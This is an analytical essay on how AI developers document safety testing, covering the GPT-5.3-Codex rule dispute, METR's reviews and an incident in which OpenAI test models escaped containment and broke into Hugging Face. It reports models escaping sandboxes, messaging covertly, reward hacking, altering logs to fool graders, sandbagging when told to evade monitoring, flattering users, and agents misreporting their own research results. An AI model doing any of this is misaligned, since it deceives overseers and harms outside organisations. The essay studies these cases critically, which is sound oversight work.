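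A short testing period also prevents testers from designing new experiments when the existing ones stop working. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. Anthropic reported this in its system card, so readers could at least see that the assessment was missing. Trials in which novices attempt laboratory work with an AI's help would also be hard to fit into a week, as would retesting after the developer fixed a fault.

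### How much the reports disclose

A safety report can be published on time and still contain little detail. OpenAI disclosed bad news on the day it released Astra. The model was better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and it could underperform on tests without detection when testers told it to evade monitoring. An investor or a regulator would learn more from those findings than from a prompt six-page summary.

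Free Systems' website *Model Cards* turns these reports into trading cards. It lists 28 reports from nine developers, dated between April 2025 and September 2026, including one for xAI's Grok 4.6. More than two or three companies now publish such reports, but we can't tell from a list of published reports how many models went without one.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the latest edition of an annual index that is the broadest attempt to measure disclosure. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from training data to the effects of their products on society. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18.

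Most companies published results from tests of capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the answers will score well on a test of knowledge, and readers of the system card would be unable to tell that this had happened.

Part of the fall in the average comes from changes to the index. The researchers rewrote the indicators in 2025 and made several stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, all of which did badly. Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the apparent decline. They can't explain the large drops at Meta and Mistral, but the stricter indicators may have contributed.

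The share of companies that agreed to write reports on themselves for the index also fell, from 74% of those contacted in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers gathered the information on six companies themselves, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, so a low score may partly reflect a company's refusal to write one. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team had finished the scores by then, and a colleague independently reviewed his work.

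The index in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) measures how much a company discloses, but not when it does so or whether the information is true. This is its main limitation for the study of late records. Google's score fell by only six points in the year it published the Gemini 2.5 report three weeks late. The index also covers models that are old by now, including Grok 3 for xAI and o3 for OpenAI, but not Grok 4 or any of the GPT-5 models.

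### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI published its report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on the day of release in February 2026. The report was detailed and in places unflattering. For example, it disclosed that hired testers had found six ways to consistently bypass one of the safeguards. The dispute was over a note near the end about what OpenAI's own rules meant.

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging research. It alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI may have broken the law as well as its own promise, because California's SB 53 requires large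 developers to follow their published frameworks. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation on 10 February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In the note, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, because readers might think any model rated High in cybersecurity needed these safeguards before the company used it internally. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when the rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

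In the same part of the report, OpenAI described its monitoring of the model inside the company. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring did not prevent harm in the way that a formal report on internal safeguards would require, because it reviewed activity only afterwards. This came close to admitting a violation under the Midas Project's reading, but under OpenAI's reading no such safeguards were required.

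Even the narrower reading depends on showing that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on measures of independent work. OpenAI's report also contains some evidence of autonomy, since American government testers saw the newer model make new discoveries after tens of hours of work. However, that model failed every challenge in one outside test of long, multi-stage cyberattacks.

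OpenAI rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model was that capable. It could not measure long-range autonomy well either, but it treated the lack of a positive finding as enough reason not to assume the model had that ability. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both abilities, the safeguards might have been required under either reading of the rule.

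Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". He may be right, but developers sometimes discover an ambiguity only when a rule first applies to a real model. OpenAI could also have said nothing, but it published the note and so gave critics something specific to dispute.

The note raises a different problem from a late or false record, because the developer decided what the rule required in the same document that reported its compliance. By then it knew the model's test results and which reading of the rule it needed. Every date and test result in the report could be correct, but a reader checks compliance by comparing what the developer did with what the rule required. A developer that can freely choose the reading afterward will never be found in breach of an ambiguous rule. Courts also interpret rules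 after the event, but the judge is not one of the parties, and courts often read an unclear contract against whoever drafted it.

OpenAI could strengthen its case with a dated draft or email from when it wrote the framework, showing that it meant the safeguards to apply only to highly autonomous models. That would be much better evidence than an explanation written for the release. Without such a record, it would have been safer to follow the stricter reading for GPT-5.3-Codex and change the wording for the next model. The Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI should have clarified any confusing rule before the release.

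The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI said it would make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it reported that the model had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally.

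## AI labs' safety rules rewritten after incidents

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, the safety rules at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. Two events prompted the change. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, two OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In early August, OpenAI found that it could not rule out dangerous hacking abilities in Astra, the model it planned to release next.

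Outsiders can judge a change to a lab's safety rules after an incident only if they can still find out what the old rules required and what staff knew before the harm. In the Hugging Face case, they can find out a good deal, mostly from OpenAI's own accounts.

### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes several occasions when staff noticed a problem. The "agents" in this table are copies of the models working on separate tasks.

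| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a shared message board and reaching the internet without permission | No response described |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | A second alert followed after agents' activity had crashed an internal service | Opened a security incident, preserved the service's storage and began rebuilding it |
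| 7 July | Security fixes were in place | Resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's main systems | Did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A third alert led to an investigation | Stopped the test and connected it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI knew its models were responsible | Told the public |

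OpenAI does not identify the team that noticed the problem in May, or mention anything the team wrote at the time. The responders on 27 June also discovered that agents were leaving messages for one another. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident on 5 July did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered, although two groups of employees had already seen it.

The advice of 27 June looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time. The models were taking a test of their ability to attack computers, so the on-call staff had reason to expect some odd network activity. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to excuse, because by then responders had found that agents had taken control of one of OpenAI's internal services, which was not part of the test.

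Rebuilding that service also wiped the message board, before anyone in charge understood why it mattered. OpenAI had preserved the old storage before the rebuild, and its later timeline dates the first message to 12 May, so the messages seem to have survived. But the agents had a new message board running by 8 July. If someone had read the preserved messages before the tests resumed, they would have known to look for another.

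Hugging Face, not OpenAI, detected the break-in. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, and concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network. When the companies compared findings, both had found the same stolen credentials and the same outside account. Hugging Face had gathered its findings independently, so the match is good evidence that OpenAI identified the right culprit.

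OpenAI ends its report with a long timeline of key technical events. It includes the alert of 19 July but omits the alert of 27 June and the observation in late May. The main text covers both, so OpenAI was not hiding them, but a reader who turns straight to the timeline will get a more flattering picture.

OpenAI also found that the models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that the automated grader would not notice they had cheated. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors rely on. But a completely successful attempt would be hard to observe, and Sabin (2026) points out in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that agents had also read credentials belonging to OpenAI's monitoring tool.

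### How OpenAI's explanation changed

In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident". It emphasised the models' hacking skills and the vulnerabilities they had found, and mostly promised better containment. It also mentioned, more briefly, a need for stronger alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.

Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, focused on alignment. It lists four kinds of misaligned behaviour that contributed to the incident. The models cheated to get higher scores (reward hacking), kept going on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour during training.

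Parts of this had emerged earlier. On 28 July OpenAI said the "pre-release model" in its first account was a research prototype it had never meant to release. On 8 August the programmer Willison (2026) noticed that a new OpenAI timeline began with a training run in May, whereas the company had first described a test. Later that month Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a journalist that training had slowed because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to the newsletter thezvi.

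A developer can repair a faulty test environment, but if the fault lies in the training, other models trained in a similar way may share it, including ones already on sale. The later explanation is therefore worse for OpenAI, which is a reason to believe it. OpenAI also based it on millions of records the models had produced as they worked, which it reread after the incident.

OpenAI corrected its July post much as Medicare requires doctors to correct medical records, putting dated updates at the top and leaving the original wording readable underneath. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary of the same date it wrote that they "should have", which admits fault as well as a missed opportunity.

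Both documents include OpenAI's claim that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have caught the relevant activity more than a day before the break-in. This claim deserves caution because OpenAI had improved its monitors after the incident, specifically to recognise the behaviour involved. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on the same incident is weak evidence that it would catch a different one. A fairer test would use an incident the monitor's designers had never seen. Detection was also not the only problem, since OpenAI received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

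### The attorneys general ask for the records

On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent Altman a letter from 15 state attorneys general. They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 classes of material, including records of earlier break-ins, staff complaints about safeguards, and everything about its internal investigation and public statements. They warned of sanctions for destroying or failing to keep evidence (spoliation). They also asked OpenAI to stop running such tests and to protect any employee who reported wrongdoing.

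The letter came four weeks after OpenAI rebuilt the damaged service and two weeks after a second clean-up. On 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents were using for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. Containing an intrusion means removing things an investigator will later want, so copies made beforehand matter more than a later promise not to delete anything. OpenAI says it preserved the first service's storage, and it locked the prototype away in encrypted form instead of deleting it. The attorneys general would need access to check whether anything is missing.

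They already knew from the press about some earlier warnings. Reuters had reported in July that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's controls, and that monitoring systems had been found disconnected in earlier tests. It is unclear whether the notes were the messages that OpenAI's team saw in May. The public heard about warning signs from journalists roughly a month before OpenAI published its own list. In late August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, which, unlike the letter, is a legal demand. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in even though it apparently had no legal duty to do so, since nobody was hurt.

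### Rewriting the Preparedness Framework

Under the version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* in force in July, a model with "High" abilities needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" abilities also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, executives accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

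These rules depend on knowing how capable a model is. The prototype that led the break-in was never meant for release, and OpenAI was not monitoring its reasoning during the test. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the prototype could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The test was supposed to measure those abilities, so OpenAI had to choose its precautions before it had the result. A framework that sets precautions by measured ability gave it little help with that choice. A safer rule would require developers to assume during a test that the model might have the ability being tested.

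OpenAI changed its practice before it changed its written safety rules. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra might have reached the Critical level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in part of OpenAI's training and an indefinite hold on its largest planned training run. OpenAI also made monitoring mandatory whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing these models need.

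The new rule on alerts is the clearest improvement. In June, the test continued unless somebody found a reason to stop it. Now, when the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI gave no date for the new framework. In his resignation essay of 3 October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, described the framework he had helped draft as the current one. This suggests that OpenAI had not yet replaced it, and that the company had released the first Astra model in September under the old framework, supplemented by the measures it announced in August. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, using the old framework's terms, though a new version could have kept them.

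Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that most of the old text dates from 2023 and that OpenAI said the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. The Astra findings support OpenAI's statement. But in July OpenAI had dissolved the preparedness team responsible for the framework, and other groups took over its duties, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Robinson has since left too. If another dispute arises over what the old rules meant, as it did over GPT-5.3-Codex, fewer people at the company will remember what was intended. OpenAI should keep the old version public, with dated notes explaining each change.

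### Anthropic's break-ins and the flattering GPT-4o

Anthropic followed OpenAI with a similar disclosure in July, saying that three Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. By September the count had reached four incidents, and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet.

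Like OpenAI, Anthropic first attributed the incidents to the test environment and later to the models. In September it concluded that the models had behaved in a misaligned way, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases it assessed. The assessment did not cover a further case that UK government testers had reported.

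The evidence that Anthropic assessed came from the tests themselves, but the company itself later judged that the behaviour was misaligned. OpenAI had more outside help. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers and check its main findings, and METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published a separate report on the models' behaviour. The weight their report deserves depends partly on how much the two groups could see.

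An earlier case involved flattery rather than hacking. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users found that it had begun to flatter them and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI started to withdraw the update after three days. That May, it explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its automated tests and a trial with users had given good results. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured flattery. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

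Afterwards OpenAI said that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when no metric confirmed them. Testers had doubts before the release, but we know this only because OpenAI chose to report it. The outside check came from users' complaints. A commentator at jasmi.news argued that OpenAI could have made the model less flattering all along, and that the real conflict was between safety and the company's goals for the product. If so, a new test for flattery would help only when managers were willing to delay a popular update that failed it.

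### The dispute over trial and error

OpenAI calls its general approach "iterative deployment". It releases a system, looks for problems and strengthens the safeguards in response. In his Atlantic essay, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson argued that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable.

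Robinson is a well-placed critic because he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026). He described his colleagues as smart, hard-working people at a company that "sprints from one launch to the next" (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026), and did not accuse them of bad faith. He wanted AI developers to copy nuclear power stations, where layers of backup and slow planning stop a single mistake from causing a disaster.

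OpenAI replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The August pause, which was expensive, supports this, as does the company's decision in the week of Robinson's essay to shelve the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed its safety tests. The shelved launch is the better example because OpenAI acted on a test result, whereas the August pause was partly a response to a break-in that had already happened.

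According to 华尔街见闻's Chinese account of the essay, *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, Robinson also described a failure that happened after OpenAI had tightened its safeguards. A monitor raised an alarm about a training run, but the run continued for two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute rule already applied, staff missed it by two hours.

His claim about periodic failures is true of any developer that adds safeguards only after something goes wrong. OpenAI also tests models before release, so the argument is about how many failures those tests prevent and how bad the remaining ones are. Trial and error can be done carefully. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a small version. When the company later played down the reasons for that caution, its former policy lead Miles Brundage accused it of "rewriting history" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead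 accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

Some of the causes of the break-in were visible in advance. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the test's creators had said that some might be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI could have found and removed them, or told the models they could give up, before the break-in. The best argument for trial and error is that nobody can foresee everything. OpenAI's engineers had not expected agents on separate tasks to find one another and cooperate, and a longer planning process might have missed it too.

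### Why learning from accidents worked in aviation

Aviation became safer partly by learning from crashes. Government investigators, rather than the airline, examine the wreckage and publish their findings. Flight recorders preserve what happened even if nobody wrote it down. The findings stay useful for a long time because thousands of aircraft of the same design may fly for decades. An AI developer that replaces its leading model every few months has less time to apply a lesson and can't be sure it still holds for the next model.

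Aviation investigators also study serious near misses, from which they can learn some of the same lessons without anyone dying. OpenAI had near misses on 27 June and 5 July. After the second, it repaired the vulnerabilities it knew about but did not work out why the agents had been exploiting them. Even in aviation, people sometimes learn too slowly. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after the second.

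Rewriting safety rules after incidents depends on surviving each failure. A plane crash is terrible for everyone on board, but investigators, regulators and the rest of the industry can still act on what they learn. Suppose an AI developer has 20 serious failures and learns from every one, but each has a 1% chance of causing irreversible harm on a huge scale. The chance of at least one such disaster is about 18% (1 − 0.99^20). If more capable models raise the risk per failure to 5%, it becomes 64%. If the risk stays at 1% and better testing cuts the number of failures from 20 to 5, it falls to about 5%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show why a method that suited aircraft could be reckless for a technology whose worst failures are much larger.

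A nuclear-style approach is difficult to apply to AI because engineers can calculate fairly well how a reactor will behave, but researchers cannot yet do the same for a new model. Robinson accepts this and wants developers to do the necessary research before they build much more capable systems, which would mean a long delay. Pachocki said that OpenAI also had to prepare for other developers reaching the same capabilities, and a company that stops alone does nothing to slow them. This objection would be much weaker if the leading developers slowed down together, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed with Altman's support.

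## What outsiders can conclude from a developer's own records

Most of what outsiders know about the Hugging Face break-in comes from OpenAI, the company with the most to lose from the story. Outsiders also depend on developers for most of what they know about safety testing. Developers' safety reports usually conclude that the risk is acceptably low. That conclusion is evidence of safety only if the developer would have been less likely to reach it about an unsafe system.

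### How much a clean report should reassure

Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI systems are unsafe, and 90% of the safe ones get a clean report. If 10% of the unsafe ones also get one, 10 of the 820 clean reports are wrong. Someone who knew nothing else about a system would put the risk at 10% before reading its clean report and at 1.2% afterwards. But if 80% of the unsafe ones get a clean report, 80 of the 890 are wrong, and reading one lowers the estimate only to 9.0%, even though the reports could be worded identically in both cases.

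By Bayes' rule, a clean report multiplies the odds that a system is unsafe by the share of unsafe systems that get a clean report, divided by the share of safe systems that do. The odds here start at 1 to 9. If 90% of safe systems get a clean report, the odds fall to 1 to 81 when 10% of unsafe systems also get one, but only to about 1 to 10 when 80% do.

Writing records late, selective reporting and movable thresholds all push towards the second case. The figures below are invented. Each row starts from the better test, which passes 10% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones.

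| What developers do | Clean reports, 100 unsafe systems | Clean reports, 900 safe systems | Risk after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let one test decide | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |
| Half of them decide to release first, then write a clean report regardless | 55 | 855 | 6.0% |
| Run the test 15 times and report the best result | 79 | 900 | 8.1% |
| Find a lenient reading of the rule for half of the failures | 55 | 855 | 6.0% |

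When some developers write their safety records after the decision, they also hurt the developers who don't. If readers could tell which half of developers did this, they would put the risk at 10% for that half and 1.2% for the careful half. Because they can't, a careful developer's clean report lowers their estimate only to 6.0%, which gives the developer less reason to pay for careful testing.

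In the selective case, the developer publishes only a passing run. Every run is genuine and the published result is true, but an unsafe model that passes 10% of the time has a 79% chance of passing at least once in 15 independent runs (1 − 0.9^15). If the developer published all 15 results, outsiders could tell with near certainty whether the model is safe, because an unsafe model passes one or two runs on average and a safe one passes 13 or 14.

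A developer can turn what would have been a bad report into a good one by interpreting its own safety rule leniently, as critics accused OpenAI of doing for GPT-5.3-Codex. It can also change the rule. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the company's safety framework since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Readers can use such a list to compare the old rules with the new ones, but they can't tell from the list alone whether a developer moved a threshold because the old one was badly drawn or because its models were about to cross it.

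### Who relies on the report

A regulator who approves every system with a clean report approves 10 unsafe systems in the first case and 80 in the second. Requiring a more confident conclusion wouldn't help, because a developer that would write a clean report anyway can write a more confident one.

Auditors use reports to decide where to look. In the first case, 180 systems fail to get a clean report and half of those are unsafe, so investigating them is a good use of an auditor's time. In the second, 110 fail to get one and 18% of those are unsafe. The other 80 unsafe systems have clean reports, so the auditor has no particular reason to investigate them.

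In court, a clean assessment dated before the release supports the developer's defence only if the developer would have written a different one had it known of the danger. Courts also need the earlier versions of records that were later replaced. According to a critic's list reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wrote to Congress that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked this back. By September the company had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned. Someone with both dated documents can work out when Anthropic's account changed, while someone with only the later one might think the company had understood the problem from the start.

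A developer's own managers can open any file, but they may still be wrong about what happened. In July Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did in cybersecurity tests, and found three break-ins. The search missed a set of transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. The company caught its mistake only because it was preparing to show the records to another organization. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

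Managers can also spoil their own evidence by making it obvious which answer they want. Once everybody involved with the Nimrod assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", the Ministry of Defence could learn very little from the safety case.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's 186-page August report covers February to July 2026. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Most of the eight main claims in the argument for "low" support one of three conclusions: that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is unlikely given how Anthropic trained and tested them, and that monitoring and other safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe if a model is misaligned.

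METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review "relatively lightweight". A year earlier, for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also had Anthropic's internal review, written answers to its questions and interviews with staff. Anthropic had the right to veto the 2026 review or cut any part of it, but did neither. After the company commented, METR made minor changes and kept its conclusions.

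The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the first kind of support, the models' limited abilities, and much less on alignment training or safeguards. Those limits are a reason to accept the conclusion for the models of July 2026, but that reason will get weaker as the models improve. A company with good safeguards could expect them to keep working for at least a while with a stronger model.

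On the second kind of support, METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. For the calculation, this means METR could not say how much less likely a dangerously misaligned model would have been to get the same report. METR (2026) had raised a similar doubt in March about Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. In August Anthropic listed this among the limitations of its own assessment.

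The third kind of support looked weaker in the internal version than in the public one, because examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report led the reviewers to think its monitoring was worse than the published evidence suggested. A careful reader of all 186 public pages would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic could have removed the reviewers' comment about this from METR's review but left it in, so readers know that the public version overstates the quality of the monitoring, though not by how much.

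In May, METR had also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not its argument when it reviewed an earlier claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary of the survey counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded instead by its own tests and by the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

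A third review shows selective reporting in a single public sentence. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence matched the central estimate but omitted the uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

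METR had much better access for that work, but readers did not. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, particularly for anyone who thinks the industry is already moving too fast. But the redactions still leave the public relying on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as METR acknowledged.

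Anthropic also deserves credit for the bad news it volunteered. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses several admissions, including that the company had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had let unmonitored agents run with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter meant to stop misuse for chemical and biological weapons, and revised its earlier rating of that risk. A developer that reported no problems regardless of what happened would not have published any of this. But Anthropic itself had missed the gap, so no reader of the earlier report could have known that the rating was too favourable.

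### Results that outsiders cannot repeat

METR depended on Anthropic for access. Other readers have only the published system card, so it matters to them which results they can check by running the same test. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined this question for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It compared the models' system card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models directly.

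Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary evaluation methods. Others needed a very large computing budget or settings that customers can't select. When Simula published its analysis, outsiders couldn't reproduce even the simplest results, because a US export-control order had led Anthropic to shut down both models worldwide.

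The card also contained bad results that a hurried reader could miss. The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks by working against attempts to test and evaluate it. The model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking hidden malicious instructions, and the model handled self-harm risk less well. Anthropic reported all this, but in Simula's view it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline.

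Simula found similar setbacks in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. It thought Anthropic told readers more than OpenAI or Google did about how its models compared with competitors' and about test questions that had leaked into the training data. But Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details of those leaks. It had also added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. Anyone who tests the released model on such a task may therefore underestimate the model's ability.

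### Records drafted by AI

Models increasingly do the work that safety records describe. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and covers research in general, so AI could draft a higher or lower share of safety documents. Anthropic's August report includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk. This review is informative only if Claude would have criticised a bad assessment.

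Epoch AI, a research group, has tested how well agents report on their own work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a new training method. Epoch compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for speed, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's did not improve performance.

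Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. Like the developer that runs a test 15 times, the agents had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would sometimes give a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol left its reruns out. Both agents also described their methods at length and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye considered the write-ups misleading about whether the methods were new or useful, but not directly untrue.

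Epoch's researchers read the transcripts, which the computer had recorded while the agents worked, and found that they contradicted the summaries the agents wrote afterwards. A company that keeps an agent's summary but deletes the transcript loses the better evidence.

Agents can also do the technical work without judging well what it proves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original papers rejected both results. One recurring fault was that the agents misjudged how good research must be to deserve publication. An agent with the same fault could run every safety test correctly and still declare a model safe on too little evidence.

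AI drafting also makes it harder to establish who knew what. An engineer who runs a test 15 times and reports one result knows about the other 14. If an AI agent does the same, the manager who signs the report may not know, and a court that asks what the company knew could find that no human there knew about the other runs.

### Testing the model instead of reading about it

Given these weaknesses, outsiders may reasonably prefer to test a released model themselves, without relying on its developer's description of it. For questions about how the model behaves today, such tests are usually better evidence than anything the developer writes. In November 2026, for example, Hong tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment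 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that the UK AI Security Institute ran Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise 43 times and saw it go beyond the permitted scope in nine runs, affecting real people and organisations.

The British testers had special access, though. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards against hacking that it keeps on its generally released models, so an ordinary customer could not have run the same exercise. Direct testing is also getting harder, even on public models, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. When a model can complete nearly every task in a test, the test no longer shows how much more the model can do.

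The public also cannot test a model that the developer has not released. Anthropic's August report describes the situation on 15 July 2026, when the company's most capable model was an internal one called Model 2. An unreleased model can still do harm, as OpenAI's prototype did at Hugging Face. Even METR's study of Anthropic's research speed used test scores, internal figures and interviews, and METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

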